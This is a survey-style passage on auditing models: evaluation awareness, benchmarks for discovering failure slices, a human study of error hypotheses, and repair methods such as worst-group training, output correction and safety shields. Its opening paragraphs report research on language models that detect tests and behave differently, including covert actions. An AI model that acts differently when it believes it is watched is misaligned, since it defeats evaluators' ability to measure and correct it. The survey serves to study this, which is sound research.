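An audit can also miss a behaviour because the model acts differently when a prompt looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that also covers any other sensitivity to signs of testing. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction. A model may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

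*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of six models with public weights to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. At the best layer, the classifier scored a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that the models behave differently when tested, because a model may represent the difference without acting on it.

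Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment in which explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found weaker effects. In one, only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. In the other, a model's statements that it was being tested had little connection with what it did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness was measured.

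Where behaviour does depend on signs of testing, a map made only from tests can be badly wrong. Suppose a model gives harmful advice on some topic in 1% of conversations that look like tests and 10% of those that don't. If 95% of a developer's prompts look like tests, the measured rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 1.45\%$$

If only 5% of real conversations look like tests, the failure rate in use is 9.55%. Adding more prompts of the same kind would make the 1.45% estimate more precise but would not correct it. The ranking of regions can also be wrong. If a second topic had a 3% failure rate whether or not the conversation looked like a test, its estimated rate would be about twice the first topic's, but its rate in use would be less than a third of the first's.

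The tests in this example cover a narrower region than the developer intended because they are limited mostly to prompts that are about the topic and also look like tests. They include almost no prompts that look like ordinary use. Describing a prompt as real doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told they were in deployment still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested.

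Developers can compare their tests with real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this by counting how often the model said it was being tested. The rate in tests was consistent with the rate in deployment, except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safety training. The report acknowledges that a model may detect a test without saying so. Similar rates of such statements also don't establish that harmful behaviour is equally common in both settings.

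To measure directly how often a language model fails in real use, a developer would have to judge a random sample of real conversations. This raises privacy concerns, and the sample must be large when failures are rare. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the developer would have to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

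## Testing whether the discovered groups are real and useful

A discovery method gives a developer a list of groups but no correct list to compare it with. Some groups may be accidents of the clustering, and the model's worst failure may be missing. To learn how often a method succeeds, researchers plant a slice: they arrange for a model to fail on a chosen group, hide the group labels from the method, and check whether the method finds the group.

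### Three ways to plant a failure

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests, which they call settings, to evaluate Domino. Each setting combines a labelled dataset, a model, and at least one slice on which the model does badly. They took data with known categories or attributes, including ImageNet, CelebA faces, chest X-rays and brain recordings, and altered it to imitate causes of failure that other researchers had reported.

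For a rare slice, one subclass, such as photographs taken at night, was limited to 1 to 10% of its class. For a correlation slice, the data were selected so that two things usually appeared together, such as birds and sky, which encourages a bird detector to respond to the sky. For a noisy slice, between 1 and 30% of one subclass was given wrong labels. Each setting was kept only if a model trained on it was more than 10 percentage points less accurate on the slice than elsewhere.

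A trained model may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and the test counts it as a miss when a method returns one of these real failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore simulated the predictions in some settings, concentrating errors in the planted slice and scattering the rest at random. The planted slices then account for nearly all the systematic errors, but a simulated model has no internal layers, so these settings can't test methods that use the model's own embeddings.

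In every setting, the method searches for groups in one part of the data, and the experimenters apply those groups to another part. The score is the precision@10 of the group that best matches the planted slice. It doesn't measure coverage, since a group can score 1.0 if its ten best examples all belong to the planted slice, even when that slice contains a thousand examples.

### How much Domino recovered

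Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. On rare and noisy slices in natural images, its clustering step had an average precision@10 of 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method when both used CLIP's embeddings.

A much simpler baseline did better on correlation slices. It sorts images by their true and predicted labels, without clustering, so that all the false alarms form one group and all the misses another. This may work because most of the errors in one group can come from the planted slice. Suppose 50 of 500 photographs without birds show sky, and a detector wrongly reports a bird in 30 of those 50 and in 9 of the other 450. The planted slice then contains 77% of the 39 false alarms. A rare slice can make up a much smaller share of its group. If 10 of 500 bird photographs show penguins, and the detector misses 5 penguins and 49 other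 birds, only 9% of the misses are penguins. A high score on correlation slices is therefore weak evidence that a method can separate one kind of failure from another.

*Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a Stanford AI Lab blog post by Domino's creators, reports that embeddings trained on both images and text beat image-only ones by at least 9 points. But in the published paper, the lead with simulated models was 9 points for natural images and 7 points for X-rays. With trained models, which are the more realistic case, there was no difference for natural images.

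Domino also suggests names for each slice. In natural images, its first choice from thousands of phrases was the planted slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice, so a user who reads only that phrase would be misled more often than not. A correct name was among its top ten choices in 49 to 57% of settings.

### SpotCheck and its complete answer key

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces SpotCheck, a test designed to measure false discoveries as well as misses, which requires knowing every slice on which a model fails. SpotCheck generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text, and trains a network to detect whether a picture contains a square. Each dataset varies six to eight features, such as an object's colour or the background's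 texture. Each planted slice fixes five to seven features, for example "a grainy background, a striped square and orange text".

Plumb and colleagues planted each slice by giving the wrong label to every training image in it. The resulting networks were 99% accurate outside the planted slices and almost always wrong inside them, so they could have few other systematic failures.

A group $G_k$ that a method returns belongs to a planted slice $B$ if at least 80% of its images come from that slice:

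$$\frac{|G_k \cap B|}{|G_k|} \ge 0.8$$

The method has found a planted slice $B$ if the groups that belong to $B$ together contain at least 80% of it. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted slice.

Suppose a planted slice has 100 images, and a method returns one group of 50 that contains 45 of them and another group of 50 that contains 40 others. Both groups belong to the slice, and together they cover 85% of it, so the method has found it. But if a method merges two planted slices of 100 images each into one group of 200, each slice supplies only half of the group. The method then misses both slices and makes a false discovery, even though the model fails on every image in the group. Plumb and colleagues found that such merging explained a significant part of all the methods' failures.

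### PlaneSpot

Plumb and colleagues also proposed a simple method, PlaneSpot, as a comparison. It compresses the tested network's final-layer embeddings to two dimensions, on the reasoning that clustering is easier with fewer dimensions. It then adds the network's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate and fits a Gaussian mixture model. It chooses the number of clusters using a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones, so the user doesn't have to.

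PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster with 20 errors among 25 images scores 0.8 × 20 = 16, and one with 30 errors among 100 images scores 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the smaller cluster, with its higher error rate, ranks first.

The comparison covered 100 combinations of dataset, planted slices and network. Plumb and colleagues then repeated the discovery test with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. For this test, they planted failures on groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in networks that detect animals, and lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%.

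| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The false discovery rates leave out cases where a method found none of the planted slices, which probably favors Barlow most. The results for photographs don't include false discovery rates because the networks could also have natural failures that nobody had listed.

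Even with the looser thresholds, every method found far fewer slices in photographs. Plumb and colleagues therefore warn against using a SpotCheck score to predict success on real images, though they think the trends are more likely to hold there.

### Where the methods fail

All the methods found a smaller share of the planted slices as the number per network rose from one to three. This matters because a network in use may have many failures, and earlier tests had mostly planted only one.

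Narrower slices were also harder for every method except Spotlight. Adding a feature with two equally common values to a slice's definition halves the number of images in the slice, so a method has fewer errors to work with. All the methods, including Spotlight, had more trouble with slices defined partly by whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.

Two settings of Spotlight had nearly identical average results but differed in how well they found broad and narrow slices, so there may be no single setting that is best for all the failures in one model. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 extra cases with known answers, which a developer with an ordinary model wouldn't have.

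The drop in performance for multiple and narrow slices also appeared in the photographs. However, only 65 of the 90 networks learned all the failures that the experimenters had tried to plant. The others did better than intended on some mislabelled groups, and networks learned the planted failures on narrow slices less often when there were several. Plumb and colleagues therefore ran further experiments that varied either the number of slices or their narrowness while holding the other constant. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a network had one broad planted slice, but PlaneSpot did better when it had several.

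### The same methods in a different order

Domino's creators released 984 models and their planted slices in a public collection called dcbench, which Yu and colleagues later used to test MCSD. They kept the planted slices but also reported compactness. Precision@10 was:

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
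| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

PlaneSpot came first in both of Plumb and colleagues' experiments but last here on every type of slice. This may be partly because of how the experimenters planted the failures. A SpotCheck network gets almost every image in a planted slice wrong and other images right, so its final layer, which PlaneSpot searches, has to distinguish the two. In dcbench, a network may do badly on a rare subclass without representing it as a separate group, and CLIP's embeddings may then separate it better. The scoring also differs, since SpotCheck requires a method to recover most of a slice and precision@10 requires only ten good examples.

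MCSD's lead is more convincing because its creators didn't design the test. But its average precision, which also reflects how well a method ranks the rest of the slice, was only 52% for rare slices and about 40% for the other two types. A user who looked beyond the first few images would see many that didn't belong to the slice.

Scores can also differ between versions of one test. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) compares a newer method with PlaneSpot on SpotCheck datasets that have four variable features instead of the original six to eight. Datasets with fewer features are simpler, so its results aren't directly comparable with those in the first table.

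### GESD and errors that nobody planted

The older image benchmarks also leave little room for improvement. On Waterbirds, four of the eight methods that Zhang and colleagues compared had a perfect precision@10. NICO++ is harder, and experimenters can vary the strength of its misleading link between objects and backgrounds. At the strongest link, Domino scored 0.27 and GH-ESD scored 0.69.

Zhang and colleagues built GESD (Grounded Error Slice Dataset) to test slice discovery on individual objects instead of whole images. They ran four object detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three computer-vision researchers studied the errors and defined 21 slices for detection, such as red traffic signs that a detector mistakes for stop signs, and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500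 hours matching errors to these slices and correcting the outlines.

The failures in GESD are natural, unlike those of a network trained on deliberately wrong labels. The ground truth is still partly artificial, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's output with the correct one for every object outside the defined slices. This prevents unlisted failures from confusing the scores, but it also removes any failure that the three researchers overlooked, so GESD can't test whether a method finds failures that experts miss.

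In detection, when both methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GH-ESD's precision was only slightly higher than HiBug2's for the top five examples (0.78 against 0.77), but its lead was larger for the top twenty (0.66 against 0.52). GH-ESD's precision for the top ten was 0.79 for missed objects and 0.64 for false alarms. In segmentation, it averaged 0.81 but scored zero on surfboards lying on land.

FACTS, a clustering method, scored perfectly on Waterbirds but only 0.28 on GESD. Part of the drop comes from how Zhang and colleagues adapted it. FACTS works on whole images, so they marked an entire photograph as wrong if any object in it was wrong. The low score therefore doesn't show that clustering would fail if it were applied to each object separately.

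The experts' slices are also short verbal descriptions, like the hypotheses GH-ESD generates. This may favour GH-ESD over methods that form groups without using words. An independent team's list of slices would be a fairer test.

### What people conclude from a group

A method can recover a slice without helping anyone understand it. In Singla and colleagues' study of Barlow, practitioners described groups of errors, but nobody checked whether the model did worse on new images that fitted their descriptions. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran that check in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*.

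Fifteen computer-science students with some training or experience in machine learning took part in the study. The model was a network that detects objects in COCO photographs, with no planted failures. For five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli, the researchers prepared groups of 20 images using Domino, PlaneSpot, or a baseline that picked misclassified images at random. Each student saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which source a group came from. For each group, the student described where the model underperforms, marked the images that matched the description, and rated how hard the group was to describe. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each of 60 groups.

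To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve photographs similar to the description and confirmed by hand which ones matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a retrieved sample of the same kind of object. Only 136 hypotheses had the required 15 matching photographs.

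| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Matching images out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The students found the groups from both Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, but the hypotheses from PlaneSpot's groups were not clearly more accurate, and about half of them were wrong.

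The baseline's 35% shows that people can often guess a real weakness from unsorted errors, perhaps because small or partly hidden objects are hard for most detectors. A discovery method should get credit only for what it adds to this baseline.

PlaneSpot had beaten Domino on planted failures in COCO photographs, but Domino did better in the human study. Favouritism can't explain PlaneSpot's weaker result, because the same four researchers created it and ran the study. However, the 24-point gap is only about 2.3 times its standard error, and it was not significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The result is a reason not to choose a tool using planted slices alone, but it doesn't prove that Domino is better for people.

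### Coherent groups and wrong conclusions

Johnson and colleagues found no link between how many images in a group matched a hypothesis about the model's failure and whether that hypothesis was correct. The correlation was only 0.06. Many researchers had treated this kind of coherence as a sign that a group revealed a real failure. Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot.

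The way these methods select images can explain this. Suppose a network correctly detects 180 of 200 zebras photographed with people. A method that looks for similar errors may return the other 20. A viewer who sees only those 20 will naturally conclude that the network fails on zebras photographed with people, even though it detects 90% of them.

People also interpret the same group differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three disagreed for 30%. One group they agreed on showed broccoli on pizza. A developer who collects new data based on one person's description might therefore collect different data than a colleague would.

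Several students wanted to see more images to check their ideas. Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that let users test a hypothesis immediately and that search for counterexamples, such as correctly detected zebras in images with people. AdaVision prioritizes images that resemble earlier failures, so it could strengthen a mistaken idea instead.

### Limits of the human study

The study is small, and its 180 hypotheses aren't independent, because each student wrote 12 and three students saw each group. Computer-science students may also interpret images differently from people who know the subject, such as doctors looking at X-rays.

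The check is approximate. CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical photographs, and the network detected broccoli in 88% of the retrieved sample but only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The team therefore compared one retrieved sample with another. In a trial with five hypotheses, a different way of retrieving images lowered accuracy on the matching photographs from 47% to 30%. This 17-point drop is nearly as large as the 20-point threshold for a correct hypothesis, although the study's main findings held under every version the team tried.

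Johnson and colleagues describe the photographs as new, but they drew them from the same test set that the methods had searched. Some errors that prompted a hypothesis could therefore have also counted as evidence for it. This would matter most for narrow descriptions with few matching photographs. The study excluded the 44 hypotheses without enough matches, so it provides the least evidence about rare failures.

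### The failures that every method missed

Domino's 36% recovery rate is for planted slices, and its rate for a model's natural failures could be higher or lower. Its discovery rate varied with the data, from 0.38 to 0.64 between Plumb and colleagues' photographs and shapes. Planted slices may be easier to find than natural ones because the model is wrong on nearly every member, or harder if their definitions combine more features than any natural failure would.

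Even after successfully planting a failure in a network, researchers may not know its true boundary. If the network does badly on "elephants with people", the real problem may be a smaller group that the dataset's labels can't identify, such as elephants with riders. A method that returned only the images with riders could be more accurate than the answer key but get a low score for coverage.

The human study needs no answer key, but it checks only the hypotheses that people formed, so it can show that a reported failure is false but cannot find failures that nobody reported. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, and advise them to keep testing on accurately labelled, representative data.

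A developer can also use such data for a partial check by drawing 200 errors at random and counting how many fall in groups that have held up on new images. If 120 do, the other 80 may be scattered mistakes, or they may include a group that no method has found.

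## Using the regions to repair or restrict a model

After confirming on new data that a model fails in a region, a developer can change the training, the trained model or its outputs, or stop relying on the model there. The temperature alarm needed only a lower threshold, but most models have no single number that controls only one failure.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare group has little influence on the result. Suppose 5% of cases belong to such a group. A model that is wrong on 40% of the group and 1% of the other cases has an overall error rate of 2.95%. A second model that is wrong on 10% of the group and 4% of the other cases has an overall error rate of 4.3%. Ordinary training favours the first model, although many developers would prefer the second.

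Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced GEORGE, which finds hidden groups and then trains for the worst of them. It first trains a network in the ordinary way and clusters the images of each class by their final-layer embeddings. It then trains a new network to minimise the highest average loss in any cluster $g$:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

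Clustering can find these groups because a difference in error rate means that they are at least partly separable in the network's final layer. If the network represented two groups identically there, it would have the same error rate on both.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
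| CelebA, blond or not | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| Digits with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |

The abstract reports a larger gain of up to 22 percentage points. Sohoni and colleagues got this result on Waterbirds when they chose the final version of each network using validation data that contained more examples from the rare groups.

In CelebA, the model was least accurate on blond men. The cluster that best matched this group contained 88% of the blond men in the training data, but they made up only 14% of its images. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered embeddings from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, blond men made up 93% of the matching cluster, and accuracy on the group rose to 87.3%, compared with 89.3% when training used the true group labels. The imprecise cluster had therefore limited the repair, though on the other datasets the pretrained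 embeddings did worse than the model's own.

GEORGE didn't help with skin lesions. Many photographs of benign lesions contain a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify, and the network did worse on those without one. Training with the true group labels didn't help either. Lesions without a patch made up about half of the benign images, so the network didn't do worse on them because they were rare. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish failures caused by imbalance, which reweighting can fix, from failures on groups that are inherently hard to tell apart from another class.

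A developer without group labels could also overestimate the repair. A model trained with GEORGE on CelebA had 70.8% accuracy on the worst cluster but 53.7% on the worst true group.

### One correction for each description

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) instead uses language to explain a model's errors. For each class, it compares the average embedding of correctly classified images with that of misclassified ones, then retrieves captions or sentences from medical reports that match the difference. GPT-4o turns these into hypotheses about what the model relies on, such as a chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

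For each hypothesis, LADDER then estimates which images show the property it describes. It builds a dataset balanced between images with and without that property and retrains only the network's last layer on it, which gives one corrected version of the layer per hypothesis. For a new image, LADDER uses the version whose property the image matches most strongly.

The table compares LADDER with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which also retrains the last layer but needs group labels. The figures are accuracy on the worst group, which for the medical datasets means ill patients without the telltale feature:

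| Dataset | Before | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 62.2% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| NIH chest X-rays | 60.3% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| RSNA mammograms | 69.8% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| VinDr mammograms | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

The original model's accuracy on chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung and no drain is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues also report a figure of only about 31%, perhaps because they used LADDER's estimates to define the group in that case.

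LADDER's choice of version at run time is also odd, because an X-ray without a drain matches "chest drain" poorly and LADDER may assign it to a version corrected for something else. This may do little harm when several hypotheses describe the same shortcut, as "boat", "lake" and "ocean" do for Waterbirds.

### Training on enumerated violations

For a control system, the repair can start from a map of the states that violate a specification. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network $V$ that labels a state $x$ of a machine safe when $V(x) \le 0$. A solver must then prove that every state labelled safe obeys the safety constraint, such as a robot arm not hitting a wall, and leads to another state labelled safe.

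An earlier method looked for violations by adjusting one state at a time, which can miss failures elsewhere. Clement and colleagues instead train random decision trees to find boxes of violating states, much as RF-ProVe finds preimages. They draw states from these boxes, discard any that don't violate the requirements, and train $V$ on the rest. When the search finds no more violations, the solver completes the proof or returns a counterexample for further training.

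A successful proof leaves no violations in the modelled system. But a network that labelled every state unsafe would also pass, so the comparison measures how many of the truly safe states $V$ labels safe:

| Task | Earlier method | With enumeration | Seconds, earlier | Seconds, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
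| Small racing car | no proof | 61.6% | over 9,000 | 1,729 |
| Cart and pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |

Each figure is an average over three starting points, and the earlier method's times varied widely. The safe region grew substantially only for the robot arm, although the racing car had no proved region before. For the cart and pole, Clement and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to curved boundaries, which boxes fit poorly.

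### Editing a tree or moving a threshold

A solver can also change a trained model directly. In Gisolfi's experiment on congressional voting records, the solver Z3 searched for new thresholds that would correct one misclassified record without lowering the forest's accuracy on previously seen records. In one tree, it raised the threshold for the vote on education spending from 0.5 to 1.5. The data code a vote against as 0, a vote in favour as 1 and a missing vote as 2, so the change moved votes in favour from the branch with missing votes to the branch with votes against.

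Where the recorded votes don't distinguish two forests, the solver can choose the one that gets the chosen record right. But the requirement doesn't ensure that the new rule is politically sensible or that the forest stays accurate on future records. If the solver proves that no allowed edit exists, the developer knows that correcting this record by changing thresholds must reduce accuracy on other records. Gisolfi found searching for such an edit the most computationally demanding of his diagnostic experiments, because the solver has to account for every record while it changes the forest.

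His clinical experiment used two forests that classified whether an alarm at a patient's bedside was severe enough to call a doctor. Both used the same patient data, but one was trained on a doctor's labels and the other on a nurse's. The experiment changed only the threshold $T$. A leaf votes "high severity" if the share of severe cases among its training examples is at least $T$. Lowering $T$ can only add such votes, so at some point the forest will satisfy any rule that requires a high-severity classification.

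Gisolfi tested six rules in small neighbourhoods around the training data, extending 0.08 standard deviations from each point. The highest thresholds that satisfied them were:

| Condition that must trigger "high severity" | Doctor's labels | Nurse's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen at most 75% | 0 | 0.27 |
| Heart rate at most 20 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Heart rate above 130 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| More than 30 breaths a minute | 0.02 | 0.37 |
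| Oxygen at most 85% and more than 30 breaths | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Blood pressure above 150 over 100 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the nurse's forest satisfies three of the rules. Lowering the threshold to 0.27 increases that to five, but may also add false alarms for patients none of the rules cover. The blood-pressure rule holds only at a threshold of zero, where the forest classifies every case as severe. When Gisolfi widened the neighbourhoods to 0.25 standard deviations, the threshold for the combined oxygen and breathing rule fell from 0.50 to 0.18.

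Gisolfi argues that tuning the threshold removes the need for a separate check on the forest's outputs. For conditions this simple, though, a direct override would be more precise. A program could return "high severity" whenever blood oxygen is at most 75% and leave all other outputs unchanged. However, a forest that misses such an obvious emergency may also fail at 76%, where the override would not apply.

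### Auditing and correcting the outputs

Some repairs treat the model as a black box and adjust only its predictions. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) uses a small labelled dataset to audit the model for groups whose average prediction is too high or too low. The method corrects the predictions for one group, audits the new predictions and repeats. The model is multiaccurate when no group that the audit can identify has an average error above a chosen limit.

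The simplest form of the correction adds the average difference between outcome and prediction, $\Delta$, to every prediction in the group. For example, a lender audits its model on 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are self-employed. The model gives half of these 200 a 50% chance of repaying and the other half 70%, so its average prediction is 60%. 150 of them (75%) repay, so the correction adds 15 percentage points to each self-employed applicant's prediction.

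Multicalibration, from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), is stricter. It requires predictions to be right on average among the members of a group who received about the same prediction. The audit therefore examines the two halves separately:

| Self-employed applicants | Actually repay | Original prediction | Multiaccuracy correction | Multicalibration correction |
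|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 80% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Other 100 | 70% | 70% | 85% | 70% |

The first correction makes the group's average right, but it spoils the second half's predictions, which were already accurate. A lender who requires a 75% chance of repayment would then approve the second half and refuse the first, even though the first half repays more often. Multicalibration adds 30 points for the first half only, so the lender approves the first half and refuses the second.

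Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it, which is why the audit has to run again. The process still ends, because each correction reduces the mean squared error on the audit data by at least

$$P(S)\,\Delta^2$$

where $P(S)$ is the group's share of the data. The 15-point correction reduces it by 0.2 × 0.15², or 0.0045, and the multicalibration correction by 0.1 × 0.3², or 0.009. If the audit ignores groups smaller than 5% of the data and errors below 0.1, each step reduces the squared error by at least 0.0005. It can't exceed 1 at the start, so there can be at most 2,000 steps.

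Kim and colleagues prove that their procedure keeps a model accurate on any group where it was already accurate, provided that the audit can identify the group. In the example, this guarantee covers the second half of the self-employed only if the audit can distinguish it from the first half. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that, for any collection of large groups, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

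A developer can use either method without knowing why the model was wrong, but needs enough labelled cases to set some aside from the audit for checking the final predictions.

*Discover, Explanation, Improvement* (2022) tests a cruder correction for language tasks: reversing the model's predictions on inputs that a detector flags as likely errors. With two classes, this helps only if more than half of those predictions are wrong. A slice with a 40% error rate might be far worse than the model's average, but reversing every prediction there would raise the error rate to 60%.

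### Flags, overrides and abstention

A developer who can't repair a model can still warn users when an input falls in a known bad region. Gisolfi did this for his ten census forests. After a solver had listed every violation of the fairness specification, the program stored the combinations of leaves involved. Checking each new prediction then took only one extra lookup.

For 40,700 test records, the lookups raised the total running time from about 35 to 290 milliseconds. The program flagged between 1 and 303 records, depending on the forest, so fewer than 1% of the people were in a listed region for every forest, which could not be worked out from the number of violating boxes. A flag means that a similar person would receive a different prediction, but the user has to judge which prediction is right. Gisolfi left the question of whether such flags increase users' trust in the model to future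 work.

Clement and colleagues go further and let a program replace the model's action. Before a small racing car acts, their "shield" predicts the next state and checks whether $V$ labels it safe. If not, a backup controller steers instead. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the original controller crashed every time and the backup controller crashed four times, while the shielded car never crashed. On average, the shield overrode the original controller in 58% of steps.

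Five runs without a crash are encouraging but would also be fairly likely if the true crash rate were 20%. The mathematical guarantee assumes an exact model of how the car moves under the backup controller, but the simulation deliberately included delays and disturbances. The shield could also brake when the car was about to leave the safe region, so braking may explain part of its advantage over the backup controller.

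Abstention leaves the decision to a person. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and two regions account for 30 of them:

| Cases left to a person | Model still decides | Model's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Region A (40 cases, 20 errors) | 960 | 30 | 3.1% |
| Regions A and B (another 100 cases, 10 errors) | 860 | 20 | 2.3% |

A person has to handle two cases to avoid one model error in region A, and ten in region B. But people also make mistakes. If the person is wrong on 12 of the 40 cases in region A, abstaining there prevents only eight errors overall, and it would prevent none if people were wrong on those cases as often as the model.

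When a program abstains on a region, the region's purity matters as much as its error rate. With GEORGE's first cluster for blond men, a developer would have to refer about seven photographs for every one that showed a blond man. The program must also be able to check whether an input is in the region without using the correct label, which rules out regions defined by that label.

### Targeted data against random data

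A successful repair is evidence for an explanation only if a less specific repair would have done worse. More training data usually helps a model, whatever the data contain. If a region captures something particular about the failure, data from it should help more than the same amount of random data. In HiBug2, the chosen images clearly helped more than random ones for object detection, but in the bear experiment random images produced more than half of the gain.

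Clement and colleagues ran a similar comparison by replacing their enumerated boxes with uniform random states. Both versions kept only states that violated the requirements and used the same limits on stored examples and the same training updates. For the robot arm, enumeration led to a proved region after an average of 2,129 steps, while random sampling led to none within 5,000. For the pendulum, the average was 1,563 steps with enumeration and 1,934 with random sampling, but the random version varied by about 500 steps between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

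This supports using the boxes to find counterexamples, but the comparison doesn't quite use equal data. Uniform sampling finds few violations when they are rare, so the random version may have had fewer to learn from. Even with equal numbers, targeted examples could help because they are difficult, whether or not the region's description is right. A stricter test would compare the targeted examples with equally difficult ones from outside the region.

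Changing the suspected cause directly gives better evidence. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proposes edits, such as a new background, and measures how far each one moves the model's score. It compares each edit with a placebo edit of the same kind, because the editing itself might change the score. For a landbird photographed on a lake, the test edit would put the bird in a forest and the placebo would put it on another lake. If the forest moves the score much more than the second lake does, the type of background affects the output.

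### When one repair worsens another failure

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably when the model is used, such as water behind a waterbird. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. The paper's UrbanCars benchmark has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object, which both usually match the type of car.

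Alavi explains how this can happen in a simplified linear model. The car itself and each shortcut add to the evidence for the right class or subtract from it, and the model is right when the total is above zero. Suppose the car contributes 4, the background 6 and the object 3. Training on edited images with random objects removes the object's contribution, and random backgrounds remove the background's:

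| Background | Object | No repair | Object repaired | Background repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| misleads | matches | 1 | −2 | 7 |
| matches | misleads | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| misleads | misleads | −5 | −2 | 1 |

Before any repair, the model gets the second group right because a helpful object just outweighs a misleading background. Repairing the object first removes that help, so the model then gets the group wrong. Repairing the background first makes the model right on all four groups, because the car's contribution of 4 is larger than the object's 3. The order of repairs therefore matters, and a developer may not have to remove every shortcut.

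Alavi proves that adding repairs never lowers accuracy on the worst group in this model. In the example, that accuracy stays at zero after the object repair, while the number of failing groups rises from one to two. A developer who looked only at the worst group would miss the damage. In simulations, 98.4% of the losses that the theory predicted occurred. When Alavi edited only half of the training inputs, that share fell to 35%, so the exact rule depends on thorough editing. Deep networks trained on images showed the same general pattern.

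Li and colleagues' remedy handles several shortcuts together, but according to Ghosh and colleagues, developers must know the shortcuts in advance to use it. Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER, which doesn't require this knowledge, did better on UrbanCars. Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), finds the edits that change the model's score most, retrains the model on edited images, and repeats until no proposed edit has more effect than a placebo.

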